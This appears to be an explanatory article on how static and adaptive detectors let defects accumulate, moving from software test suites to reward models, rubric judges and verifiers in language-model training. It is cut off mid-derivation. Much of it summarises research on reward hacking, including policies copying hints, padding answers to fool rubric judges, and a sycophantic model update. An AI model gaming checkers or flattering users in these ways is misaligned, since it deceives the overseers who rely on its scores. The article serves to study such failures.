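# Static and adaptive detectors: how defects that escape detection accumulate, and which kind of detector human feedback training uses

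## What are static and adaptive detectors, and what are residual defects?

A detector is anything that accepts or rejects what someone or something else has made. Test suites, spam filters, and groups of people who grade a chatbot's answers are all detectors. A static detector keeps the same rule for accepting outputs while the source of those outputs changes. With an adaptive detector, the owners or an automatic process revise the rule in response to what the source now makes. Both kinds miss some defects, but over a long period they can miss different defects, and different numbers of them, especially when the source gains something by getting past the detector. This problem is old in software testing and pest control, and it now matters in practice to AI companies because they train language models by rewarding the answers that a detector scores well.

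### A test suite that nobody changes

Suppose a company sells a calendar program and releases a new version every month. Before each release, its engineers run 2,000 automated tests that they wrote for the first version and have not changed since. They ship a code change if it passes every test and send it back to the programmer if it fails any.

In this case, the programmers are the *producer*, or whatever makes the outputs being checked, and the test suite is the *detector*. A *defect* is a flaw in the code. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2024), the course outline of an international board that certifies software testers, distinguishes a defect from an error (the human mistake that introduced the defect) and a failure (what goes wrong when the flawed code runs). Some defects never cause a failure, so a lack of customer complaints is weak evidence that a release is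 sound.

The suite's *catch rate* for a type of defect is the probability that the suite rejects a defect of that type. If a change makes the program crash at startup, nearly every test fails and the catch rate is close to 1. If a change moves an appointment by an hour for anyone who crosses a time-zone border on the night the clocks change, and no test covers that situation, the catch rate is zero. A *blind spot* is a type of defect with a catch rate at or near zero.

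A *residual defect* is a defect that the detector has accepted. Testers already use the term. Karl Wiegers and Dave Card, the editors who introduced Whittaker's *What Is Software Testing?* (2000), wrote that delivered software always contains residual defects. Whittaker explains that defects usually escape because users run code that nobody tested, combine inputs in ways nobody tried, or work in an environment the testers never had. More testing helps only up to a point, because even simple software can accept a great many inputs. His example is a small window for setting a computer's clock, which has 86,400 valid times of day, not counting invalid times or the date field.

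The *undetected defect rate* is the share of accepted outputs that are defective. This differs from the share of defects that the detector misses. A careful team with a poor test suite may have a low undetected defect rate simply because it makes few defects, even if the suite misses many of them. The rate can't be calculated from the suite's own log, because the log records residual defects as passes. Estimating it requires an *audit*, a check of an accepted output by a source with better information about its correctness than the detector has. For the calendar program, an expert might read a sample of the released code line by line.

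### Beizer's pesticide paradox

Software testers call what happens to a suite like this one the pesticide paradox. Boris Beizer, who also called it the First Law, wrote in *Software Testing Techniques* (1990) that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves "a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". He added the corollary that test suites wear out, because programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits to make fewer bugs of the kinds they know about. The better the feedback and the more responsive the programmers, the faster the suite loses its value.

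Beizer wrote that the software does get better, but that under his Second Law people then build more complex software until they reach the limit of what they can manage. He warned that a company that keeps no statistics on its bugs does not know how ineffective its tests have become, and that its best-tested release ever may fail worse than any before it.

ISTQB's standard syllabus now lists the principle as "Tests wear out" and credits Beizer. According to the syllabus, the same tests become less and less effective at detecting new defects when they are repeated many times, so testers may need to change them or write new ones. The syllabus omits Beizer's reason, which is that programmers change their habits, and that omission has led to an objection.

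### The objection that bugs do not evolve

Unlike insects that survive a pesticide, bugs in a program do not breed. *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?* (2011), a blog post by a working tester, points out that repeating a check does not increase the number of bugs. Repeated tests find less because programmers fix the bugs that the tests found, which is not a paradox. Regi John, commenting under Google's *The plague of repetitiveness* (2009), had made the same point two years earlier, saying that the technique has just cleared the area where people applied it and the bugs have not grown immune.

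The tester also complained that later writers credit Beizer with a claim about repeated tests, when his law was a warning against relying on a single method. The later writers are right on this point, since Beizer's corollary is about test suites wearing out. But the tester's main objection stands, because a suite that has done its job should find fewer bugs over time. If the calendar company runs its tests, repairs the bugs they find, and runs the same tests again on the same code, the second run should find nothing, even if the program has other defects.

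Such a suite can still be worth running, because a repair may break something that used to work. Whittaker therefore thought that rerunning every old test on each new version was prudent in principle, but usually too expensive. Testers call this practice regression testing, and ISTQB makes an exception for it to its own principle. A fixed suite can still detect defects in the parts of the software it covers, but it provides little information about the rest.

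### Filtering and selection

The objection is useful because it separates two processes that the pesticide metaphor runs together.

In *filtering*, the detector removes some kinds of defects more often than others, so the remaining defects differ from the original mix even though nobody has changed their behavior. In *selection*, the producer then makes more of the kinds that got through.

Some invented numbers show the difference. In one month the calendar company's programmers submit 1,000 changes, of which 50 contain crash bugs, 50 contain date bugs, and the rest are sound. The suite catches 90 percent of crash bugs and 10 percent of date bugs, and it never rejects a sound change. The programmers withdraw every change that fails, so five crash bugs and 45 date bugs reach the customers. From the first day, filtering raises the share of date bugs from half of the defects the programmers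 made to nine tenths of the residual defects.

The following month, the programmers might behave as Beizer described and learn from the failures to avoid crash bugs, while their date bugs stay as common as before. Or they might copy the approach of code that passed, including its faulty date handling, which would make date bugs more common.

| | Crash bugs made | Date bugs made | Defects caught | Residual defects | Undetected defect rate |
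|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 | 50 | 5.3% |
| Next month, if programmers avoid what failed | 10 | 50 | 14 of 60 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Next month, if programmers copy what passed | 20 | 80 | 26 of 100 | 74 | 7.6% |

In both versions of the next month, the share of defects the suite catches falls from half to about a quarter. Customers get slightly better software than before if the programmers merely avoid what failed, but considerably worse software if they copy what passed. The company cannot tell which has happened from the suite's falling catch rate. It can find out only by auditing accepted changes.

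The objection is right about much of what testers call wearing out, but how far it applies depends on the producer. Human programmers write code the way they do for many reasons besides passing the tests. A spammer mostly selects, keeping the wordings that reached an inbox and dropping the others. When a producer selects for what gets past the detector and the detector never changes, undetected defects can keep growing from round to round.

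### Comparing clocks

"Static" and "adaptive" are better understood as describing how quickly a detector's rule changes relative to the producer's behaviour than as properties of the detector alone.

The same spam filter can be static or adaptive, depending on the period considered and how fast spammers change tactics. Suppose its owner retrains it on the first of each month, using the spam that users reported the month before. A spammer who tries a new wording every hour gets more than 700 attempts at the same rule, so over a day, or most of a month, the filter is static. Over a year, the owner revises it twelve times in response to what spammers have been sending, so for a spammer who changes tactics only once a season, it is adaptive.

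The comparison comes from game theory. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied decision-makers who sort people or messages by a rule, and people who adjust what they submit to get a better result. Earlier work had assumed that the decision-maker moves first and everyone else responds at once. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn gradually and let the decision-maker choose how often it updates. They call a decision-maker *proactive* if it updates more slowly than the people it judges, and *reactive* if it updates faster. If a spam filter stays in place for many months, it makes sense for spammers to write emails that get past it. If its owner retrains it every couple of hours, spammers who change their emails once a week gain little by studying today's version, because their results depend on how the filter behaves after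 it has reacted to them.

People can manipulate even a detector that updates quickly, by learning how it reacts and exploiting the reaction. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would register a shortage, then logged back on once fares had surged. The drivers relied on the algorithm updating quickly.

Frequent revision is also not enough to make a detector adaptive, because the revisions have to respond to what the producer now makes. A spam filter retrained every two hours on last year's mail is, for practical purposes, static.

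Randomness doesn't make a detector adaptive either. The calendar company might replace its 2,000 fixed tests with a generator that draws 2,000 new inputs before every release. A programmer could then no longer pass by handling a known list of cases. But if the generator draws from the same distribution every month, it is still static, because its probability of catching any given type of defect doesn't change. Programmers can go on making bugs that appear only on inputs it rarely draws.

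### Where detection happens in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward that developers have derived from human judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it as one part of the training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, alongside imitation of good answers and practice on problems with checkable solutions. The producer is the model being trained, which researchers call the *policy* because they think of it as a rule for choosing outputs.

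1. The policy writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. People compare the answers and mark the one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. It takes an answer and returns a score.
4. The policy writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring answers less so.

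*Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained in this order. Hired labelers chose between outputs, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the developers optimised the policy against the reward model's scores. In *iterated RLHF*, developers repeat this cycle, collecting fresh judgments on the latest policy's outputs and retraining the reward model each round.

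Detection first happens when people compare answers. If a rater prefers a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, a defect escapes and the reward model learns from that choice. Detection happens again, far more often, when the reward model scores answers during policy training without human review. The last checks come before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's checks as automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. A test suite passes or fails answers, but raters and reward models mostly rank or score them, so "accepting" a defect here means rating a defective answer above a sound one.

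The objection that bugs do not evolve mostly does not apply to this process. Step 4 is selection by design, because the training algorithm makes the policy produce more of whatever scored well. That would be harmless if the score matched what developers want, but Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". When the measured reward rises while the intended quality falls, researchers call this *reward hacking*. To detect it in an experiment, they need something like an audit. They often use a *gold reward*, a stronger evaluator that stands in for the truth and that they usually keep out of the policy's training.

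A trivial defect shows selection unusually clearly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins so often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The signal tended to score answers with a goblin or gremlin above answers to the same problem without one in 76.2 percent of the datasets that the company audited. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblins. The habit also spread to answers outside that personality, and OpenAI found many creature words in the example answers used to train a later model, GPT-5.5. A catch rate of zero would understate the problem, because this detector rewarded the defect as well as missing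 it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them toward impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before release, the automated evaluations looked good and the users in the trial liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the update. It began withdrawing the update within days and later started adding a test for flattery to its release process. The pre-release checks were a static detector during that launch, and they missed the flattery. Over the following months, OpenAI revised them in response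 to what they had missed.

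## What happens to undetected defects when the detector never changes?

When a detector never changes, the defects it misses may disappear or become dominant, depending on how often it catches defects of that kind and how much the producer gains by making them.

### A threshold for hidden defects

In a hypothetical example, a producer makes 100 outputs. Eighty are good, 15 have a visible defect that the detector catches 90 percent of the time, and five have a hidden defect that it catches 10 percent of the time. The detector never rejects a good output. After one pass, it has accepted an average of 86 outputs, of which 80 are good, 1.5 have a visible defect and 4.5 have a hidden one. The undetected defect rate is therefore 7.0 percent, down from the 20 percent defect rate before the pass. But hidden defects have risen from 25 percent of all defects to 75 percent.

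So far this is only filtering. To add selection, suppose the producer makes its next 100 outputs by copying accepted ones, and copies a defective output *b* times as readily as a good one. If *b* is 1, it has no preference. If *b* is 1.2, it copies defects 20 percent more readily, perhaps because they are quicker to make. Write *h* for the catch rate on hidden defects. In each round a fraction 1 − *h* of the hidden defects gets through, and copying multiplies them by *b* relative to good outputs:

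next ratio of hidden defects to good outputs = (1 − *h*) × *b* × current ratio

Hidden defects gain on good outputs only if (1 − *h*)*b* exceeds 1. With *b* = 1.2, *h* must be below 1/6, or about 17 percent. This detector catches 10 percent, so the ratio of hidden defects to good outputs grows by 8 percent a round (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). It starts at 5 to 80 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 36 rounds. If the detector caught 20 percent, the ratio would shrink by 4 percent a round.

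| Rounds of copying | Outputs accepted, *h* = 10% | Undetected defect rate, *h* = 10% | Undetected defect rate, *h* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 10.8% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 97.7% | 20.8% | 2.2% |
| 36 | 95.0% | 47.3% | 1.1% |

At *h* = 10 percent, the acceptance rate alone is misleading. It jumps to 99 percent within two rounds because visible defects have almost disappeared, and it is still 95 percent when nearly half of the accepted outputs are defective. An early audit could also mislead, because the undetected defect rate falls before it rises.

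A static detector therefore has a threshold catch rate. Hidden defects take over if the detector catches them at a lower rate, and die out if it catches them at a higher one. The threshold applies to each type of defect separately, so a high overall catch rate is not enough. In the first round this detector catches 14 of the 20 defects, or 70 percent, which is far above the threshold of one sixth, but the hidden ones still take over. The threshold rises with *b*. If the producer copies defects only 5 percent more readily than good outputs, a catch rate of 5 percent is enough. If it copies them twice as readily, the detector has to catch half.

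With *b* = 1, any catch rate above zero eventually removes the defect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a version of this case for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the reward. Their equations have the same form as those for natural selection, with types of answer in place of types of organism. They also let the checker reject some correct answers, so the outcome depends on Youden's index, *J*, which is the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, and the checker's errors only slow this down. If *J* is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, corrupting the rewards at random by different amounts. Its accuracy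 on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

This result is reassuring as long as the checker's mistakes are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments on a simple task in which researchers specified systematic mistakes by hand. Depending on the pattern of mistakes, the model learned late, stopped improving too early, or collapsed, and neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicted the outcome well. The reassuring result also assumes that the problems stay the same. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) covers self-play, in which a model also invents the problems it trains on, so bad rewards distort the next batch of problems. Training collapsed at noise levels where *J* was still well above zero.

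### How accepted errors grow on equal pay

In the threshold model, *b* is an assumption. A pass-or-fail checker gives an accepted wrong answer the same reward as a correct one, so it isn't obvious why a policy would come to favor the wrong one. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when this preference develops.

They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call *hacks*. Training follows the gradient of the reward, meaning that at every moment it changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Write *p* for the probability that the checker accepts an answer and *q* for the *hacked share*, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. The hacked share is the undetected defect rate under another name. The average reward is simply *p*, and the probability of a correct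 answer is *p*(1 − *q*), which changes as follows:

change in correctness = (1 − *q*) × change in *p* − *p* × change in *q*

Correctness rises as the checker accepts more answers and falls as hacks make up more of what it accepts. Reward hacking occurs when the loss is larger than the gain, so that reward goes up while correctness goes down. Suppose the checker at first accepts 70 percent of answers and 30 percent of those are hacks, so 49 percent of all answers are correct. Acceptance then rises to 80 percent. If the hacked share rises to 35 percent, correct answers rise to 52 percent of the total, so the policy has improved even though the hacked share grew. If the hacked share rises to 45 percent, correct answers fall to 44 percent.

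To find out when the hacked share grows, Moya and colleagues compare directions. A policy's parameters are a long list of numbers, and for any group of answers there is a direction in which changing those numbers raises the group's log-probability fastest. Call these directions **c** for correct answers, **w** for accepted wrong ones and **r** for rejected ones. Let *z* be the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers, which goes up exactly when the hacked share does. Then:

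growth rate of *z* = *p*(1 − *p*) × [ (**w** − **c**) · (**c** − **r**) + *q* |**w** − **c**|² ]

The hacked share grows when the part in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the second term in the brackets *hack bias*. The policy learns from all accepted answers together, so each update pushes harder toward hacks when more of those answers are hacks. This term is never negative, and it increases with *q* if the directions stay the same. Successful hacks can therefore lead to more hacks, although the directions change during training and the growth may stop.

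The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when the change that turns rejected answers into correct ones also favors hacks over correct answers. Suppose a model's rejected programs are too short, its correct programs are longer, and the wrong programs that escape detection are longer still. An update toward longer programs then favors the hacks most. If the hacks were shorter than the correct programs, leakage would be negative and counteract hack bias.

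The simplest case has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable score. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of accepted answers. The more common accepted answer displaces the other, the same winner-take-all behavior that Rad and colleagues found among correct solutions. This threshold depends on how common the defect is at the start, whereas the earlier one depended on the catch rate.

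Moya and colleagues saw this dependence in a toy problem where a policy chooses among a fixed set of answers. In every run, the same static checker initially accepted two thirds of the answers, and only the starting hacked share differed. When that share was 50 percent, correctness fell throughout the run. At 30 percent, correctness rose for a while and then fell. At 10 percent, correctness and reward both improved throughout.

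Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code from a table in the prompt. The checker tested only the last two of the answer's 12 digits. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning but the right ending, so a model could pass by copying it. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

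On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The hacked share rose from 56.2 to 97.8 percent, and all five repetitions moved in the same direction. With a different starting mixture, correctness ended at 0.5 percent. The checker's verdicts showed only the rise in acceptance, and Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor with access only to those verdicts can be relied on to find the problem.

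The result shows how completely accepted errors can displace correct answers when both earn the same reward. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers had taught the model the shortcut beforehand, and more than half of its accepted answers were already hacks when reinforcement learning began.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

The outcome was much milder with a real test suite. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of the same small coding model on 250 short Python problems. One version got its reward from the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and the other from an automatically generated set of about 105 per problem. Zhang fixed the main analysis before collecting the data, ran five repetitions of 400 steps each, and repeated the design with two other model families.

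On new problems, the version trained on the leaky tests finished 0.20 percentage points behind, and Zhang could rule out a gap larger than 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were about as common in the first steps as later. Their share stayed flat in two of the three model families and fell in the third. It also did not grow in a further run that was twice as long.

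Zhang checked all 2,821 such cases in the main experiment for false alarms by the larger test set and found real bugs in about 48 percent. But the models produced the same wrong outputs before any training, which suggests that the leaky tests rewarded existing mistakes and did not introduce new ones.

This result fits the threshold model. A test suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time, so the catch rate for that program is zero. If nothing leads the policy to favor that program over a correct one, *b* is 1, and the ratio of wrong programs to correct ones doesn't change.

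Hacks probably took over in the experiment by Moya and colleagues because copying the hint worked on every prompt, so each success made copying more likely on all of them. Zhang's wrong programs, by contrast, had little in common. All 55 in the largest group of errors were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find such a trick.

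### A weak judge and a strong judge

Many questions people ask a chatbot have no test suite to check the answers. Developers increasingly give each question a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as "names the main warning signs", and have a second language model, the judge, mark which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares two such judges, neither of which changed during training.

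The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. For a second opinion, which served as the gold reward, they used a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that were not used in the training. On other answers that medical and science experts had graded, the panel's members agreed with the experts about as well as experts agree with one another in published benchmarks.

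Before training, the researchers compared the judges with the panel's majority on the model's answers. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3 percent of criteria in medicine and 19.8 percent in science, compared with 4.8 and 5.5 percent for the strong judge.

They then tested the policy every 25 training steps on 300 questions per subject. They wanted to measure what training was adding, so they looked only at criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint and had not credited at the checkpoint before. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three panel models reject:

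exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Because a single dissenting panel member is enough to clear a criterion, the measure probably understates the problem.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

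With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. By the end, the panel found that the policy had not met most of the requirements the weak judge newly credited it with meeting. The same happened with larger policies. In medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

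Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The medical model's score under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong judge it kept nearly all of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the exact percentages could change if the runs were repeated, but the contrast appeared in both subjects.

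Both judges were static, yet the strong one prevented the rise, so the lack of change cannot by itself explain it. The strong judge did not eliminate the errors, though the threshold model suggests that a detector above the threshold would. Roughly a fifth of new credit was still undeserved at every stage.

#### More errors of the same kinds

Beizer's law speaks of a residue of subtler bugs, and it is tempting to conclude that selection against a fixed detector always pushes errors into subtler forms. Mahmoud and colleagues found little sign of this. They collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and sorted them by the judge's mistake:

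- In 36.0 percent of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some.
- In 34.6 percent, the judge gave credit for something that the answer had left unstated.
- In 29.4 percent, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects, and from the start of training to the end. The policy got more undeserved credit in the same ways as before.

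This result is good evidence against the claim that errors always become subtler, but weaker evidence that they did not become subtler at all. Language models did the sorting, the categories are broad, and an answer could get better at hinting at a missing fact while staying in the same category. The count also excludes any error subtle enough to fool even one member of the panel. Still, the threshold model predicts this result when several kinds of defect have similar catch rates and are equally worth copying.

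#### What the rubric leaves out

The strong judge had another problem that better marking would not fix. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete, but nearly three points less concise and about one point worse in relevance and overall quality. They were also less accurate.

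The rubrics are a likely reason for the decline. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9 percent penalized errors or unwanted content. If no criterion covers rambling or false asides, the catch rate for those defects is zero, however carefully the judge applies the rubric. Answers also nearly tripled in length during training. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion, so the reward favors the answers most likely to contain these defects. In the threshold model, *h* is 0 and *b* is above 1. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they did not train on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the decline went away.

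### Which errors a policy exploits

The outcome depends only partly on the judge's error rate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of error on a task where they could compute every answer's true score. They used sets of rules that allow or block requests to a computer system. The policy had to explain each decision by citing the features of the request that mattered, such as the user's role. Because the rules can be checked exhaustively, a program can list every smallest set of features that settles the decision and grade the explanation exactly.

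The researchers corrupted this exact checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where a row lists two numbers, each comes from a separate training run.

| Checker used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
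| Asks only whether the true reasons are among the cited features | 0.692 |
| Looks only at the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
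| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 |

The first two corrupted checkers in the table don't penalize citing too many features, and the policy began citing more than it needed. One late explanation cited eight features when three were enough. In the first run against the checker that tests only whether the cited features are sufficient, that checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Something similar happened with the rubrics, where the reward also favored including more.

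Heavy random noise lowered the true score about as much as padding did, but the noisy checker's own scores were low too, so its owner would have had a warning. The checker that looked only at the decision soon gave almost every answer full marks, so an algorithm that learns from differences between scores had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

The checker with a missing rule did no measurable harm, although it was out of date in the way people worry static detectors will be. It gave many answers the wrong score but still mostly ranked the better answer above the worse one, and the training algorithm depends mainly on that order. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, before training, how often a checker ranks the worse of two answers higher and whether it tends to score too high or too low. They found that, for the same amount of misordering, checkers that scored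 too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

In ten further runs with different software and models, training with the checker that tests only whether the features are enough always produced a lower true score than training with the exact checker. But the difference was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller.

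In a quite different setting, Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, also found that catch rate mattered. It was one of the factors that determined whether training with a fixed lie detector produced honest or evasive models.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added known weaknesses to a fixed judge to study how soon a policy starts to exploit them. The judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus if the answer had some irrelevant feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise, or a particular layout. The researchers kept the two scores separate so they could see when the bonus began to drive training. They tested all four features on two sets of tasks, one in following instructions and one in health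 care.

Exploitation began in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin early if the feature had accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. Blessings in health answers were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so learning to do the task well initially worked against self-praise, and exploitation began only after step 450 on both sets of tasks. This resembles the leakage term of Moya and colleagues, in which changes that improve answers also make a defect more common.

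Once exploitation had begun, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. Most features spread quickly. The layout spread slowly in the instruction-following run, and the model produced it only 66 percent of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected the speed.

In the two remaining runs nothing happened, even though the judge had the same kind of weakness and gave the same bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were so rare in those tasks that the policy would have needed many more steps to find them. The threshold model shows how long such a delay can be. With growth of 8 percent a round, a hidden defect that starts at one for every 16 good outputs needs about 36 rounds to become as common as they are. One that starts a thousand times rarer needs about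 126 rounds. During the first 36 of those 126 rounds, fewer than one output in 1,000 has the defect, and an audit of 100 outputs would most likely find nothing wrong.

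## How does a detector that learns change the long-run rate of undetected defects?

A detector that learns can hold a hidden defect at a low level when a static detector would let it take over. It usually can't eliminate the defect, because it learns from defects and has fewer to learn from as they become rare.

### Learning and forgetting

A small change to the threshold model shows where the balance lies. Keep the same imaginary producer, which copies hidden defects 1.2 times as readily as good outputs (*b* = 1.2), but let the catch rate *h* change from round to round. Write *x* for the share of the producer's outputs that have the hidden defect. Then:

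next *h* = *h* + *a* × *x* × (1 − *h*) − *d* × *h*

The term with *a* represents learning. The detector learns in proportion to *x*(1 − *h*), the share of outputs whose hidden defect it misses, with *a* setting the speed. This assumes for now that somebody tells the detector about its misses. The term with *d* represents forgetting. Each round, the detector loses a fraction *d* of its catch rate because skills fade and the defect changes form. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.02.

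In the long run, hidden defects neither gain nor lose ground only if (1 − *h*)*b* = 1. That gives *h* = 1 − 1/*b*, or 16.7 percent, which is the threshold catch rate of the static model. The catch rate in turn holds steady only if learning balances forgetting, so that *ax*(1 − *h*) = *dh*. Rearranged, this is *x* = (*d*/*a*) × *h*/(1 − *h*). When *h* is 1 − 1/*b*, the fraction *h*/(1 − *h*) equals *b* − 1, and so:

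*x* = (*d*/*a*)(*b* − 1) = 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent

The detector misses five sixths of these defects, which leaves an undetected defect rate of about 0.67 percent.

Learning speed does not affect the long-run catch rate. If the owner doubles *a*, the share of outputs with the defect halves to 0.4 percent and the undetected defect rate falls to about 0.33 percent, but the detector still catches only one hidden defect in six. An owner who judged the detector by its catch rate alone would therefore miss the benefit of faster learning.

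The defect persists because the detector forgets. If *d* is zero, the catch rate can only rise, and the defect dies out once the catch rate passes the threshold. But a detector that learns too slowly might as well be static. With these numbers, if *a* is 0.004 or less, the detector can't reach the threshold even if every output has the defect.

### A long quiet period

Reaching the balance takes a long time. As in the static example, the table starts with five hidden defects for every 80 good outputs and a catch rate of 10 percent. It leaves out the short-lived visible defects.

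| Round | Outputs with the hidden defect | Catch rate | Undetected defect rate, learning detector | Undetected defect rate, static detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | 17.5% | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 29.8% | 2.6% | 10.8% |
| 36 | 0.07% | 22.9% | 0.06% | 47.3% |
| 53 | 0.04% | 16.5% | 0.03% | 76.9% |
| 100 | 0.65% | 9.1% | 0.59% | 99.2% |
| 121 | 2.0% | 16.8% | 1.7% | 99.8% |
| Long run | 0.8% | 16.7% | 0.67% | 100% |

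The detector at first learns quickly and overshoots, and the defect nearly vanishes. The detector then has almost nothing left to learn from, so its catch rate falls below where it started and the defect comes back. The defect's second peak, at round 121, is less than a third as high as the first. Later swings keep shrinking, and close to the balance each cycle takes about 100 rounds and is a little over a third the size of the one before.

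From round 33 to round 77, fewer than one output in 1,000 has the defect, which is too few for a small audit to find. Over the same rounds, the detector's catch rate falls from 24 to 11 percent, so a company that cut its audit budget because the problem seemed solved would be cutting it while the detector was getting worse.

### The inspection game

The long-run catch rate depends only on how much the producer gains from the defect. A similar result holds in the *inspection game* from game theory, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, trace the game to work by Dresher and Kuhn on verifying arms-reduction treaties, and list later uses in tax inspection, auditing and environmental protection.

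Suppose a contractor who skips a safety step gains *g* if the client doesn't inspect and loses *L* if the client does. An inspection costs the client *c*, and catching a violation is worth *B*. If the client never inspects, the contractor always skips the step. The client should then always inspect, so the contractor should stop skipping the step, and then the client should stop inspecting. No fixed pair of choices lasts, so each side has to be unpredictable.

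If the client inspects with probability *q*, cheating earns the contractor (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* on average. When this is positive the contractor should always cheat, and when it is negative, never. The two options are equally good only if it is zero:

inspection rate = *g*/(*g* + *L*)

If the contractor cheats with probability *v*, an inspection earns the client *vB* − *c* on average, which is zero when:

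violation rate = *c*/*B*

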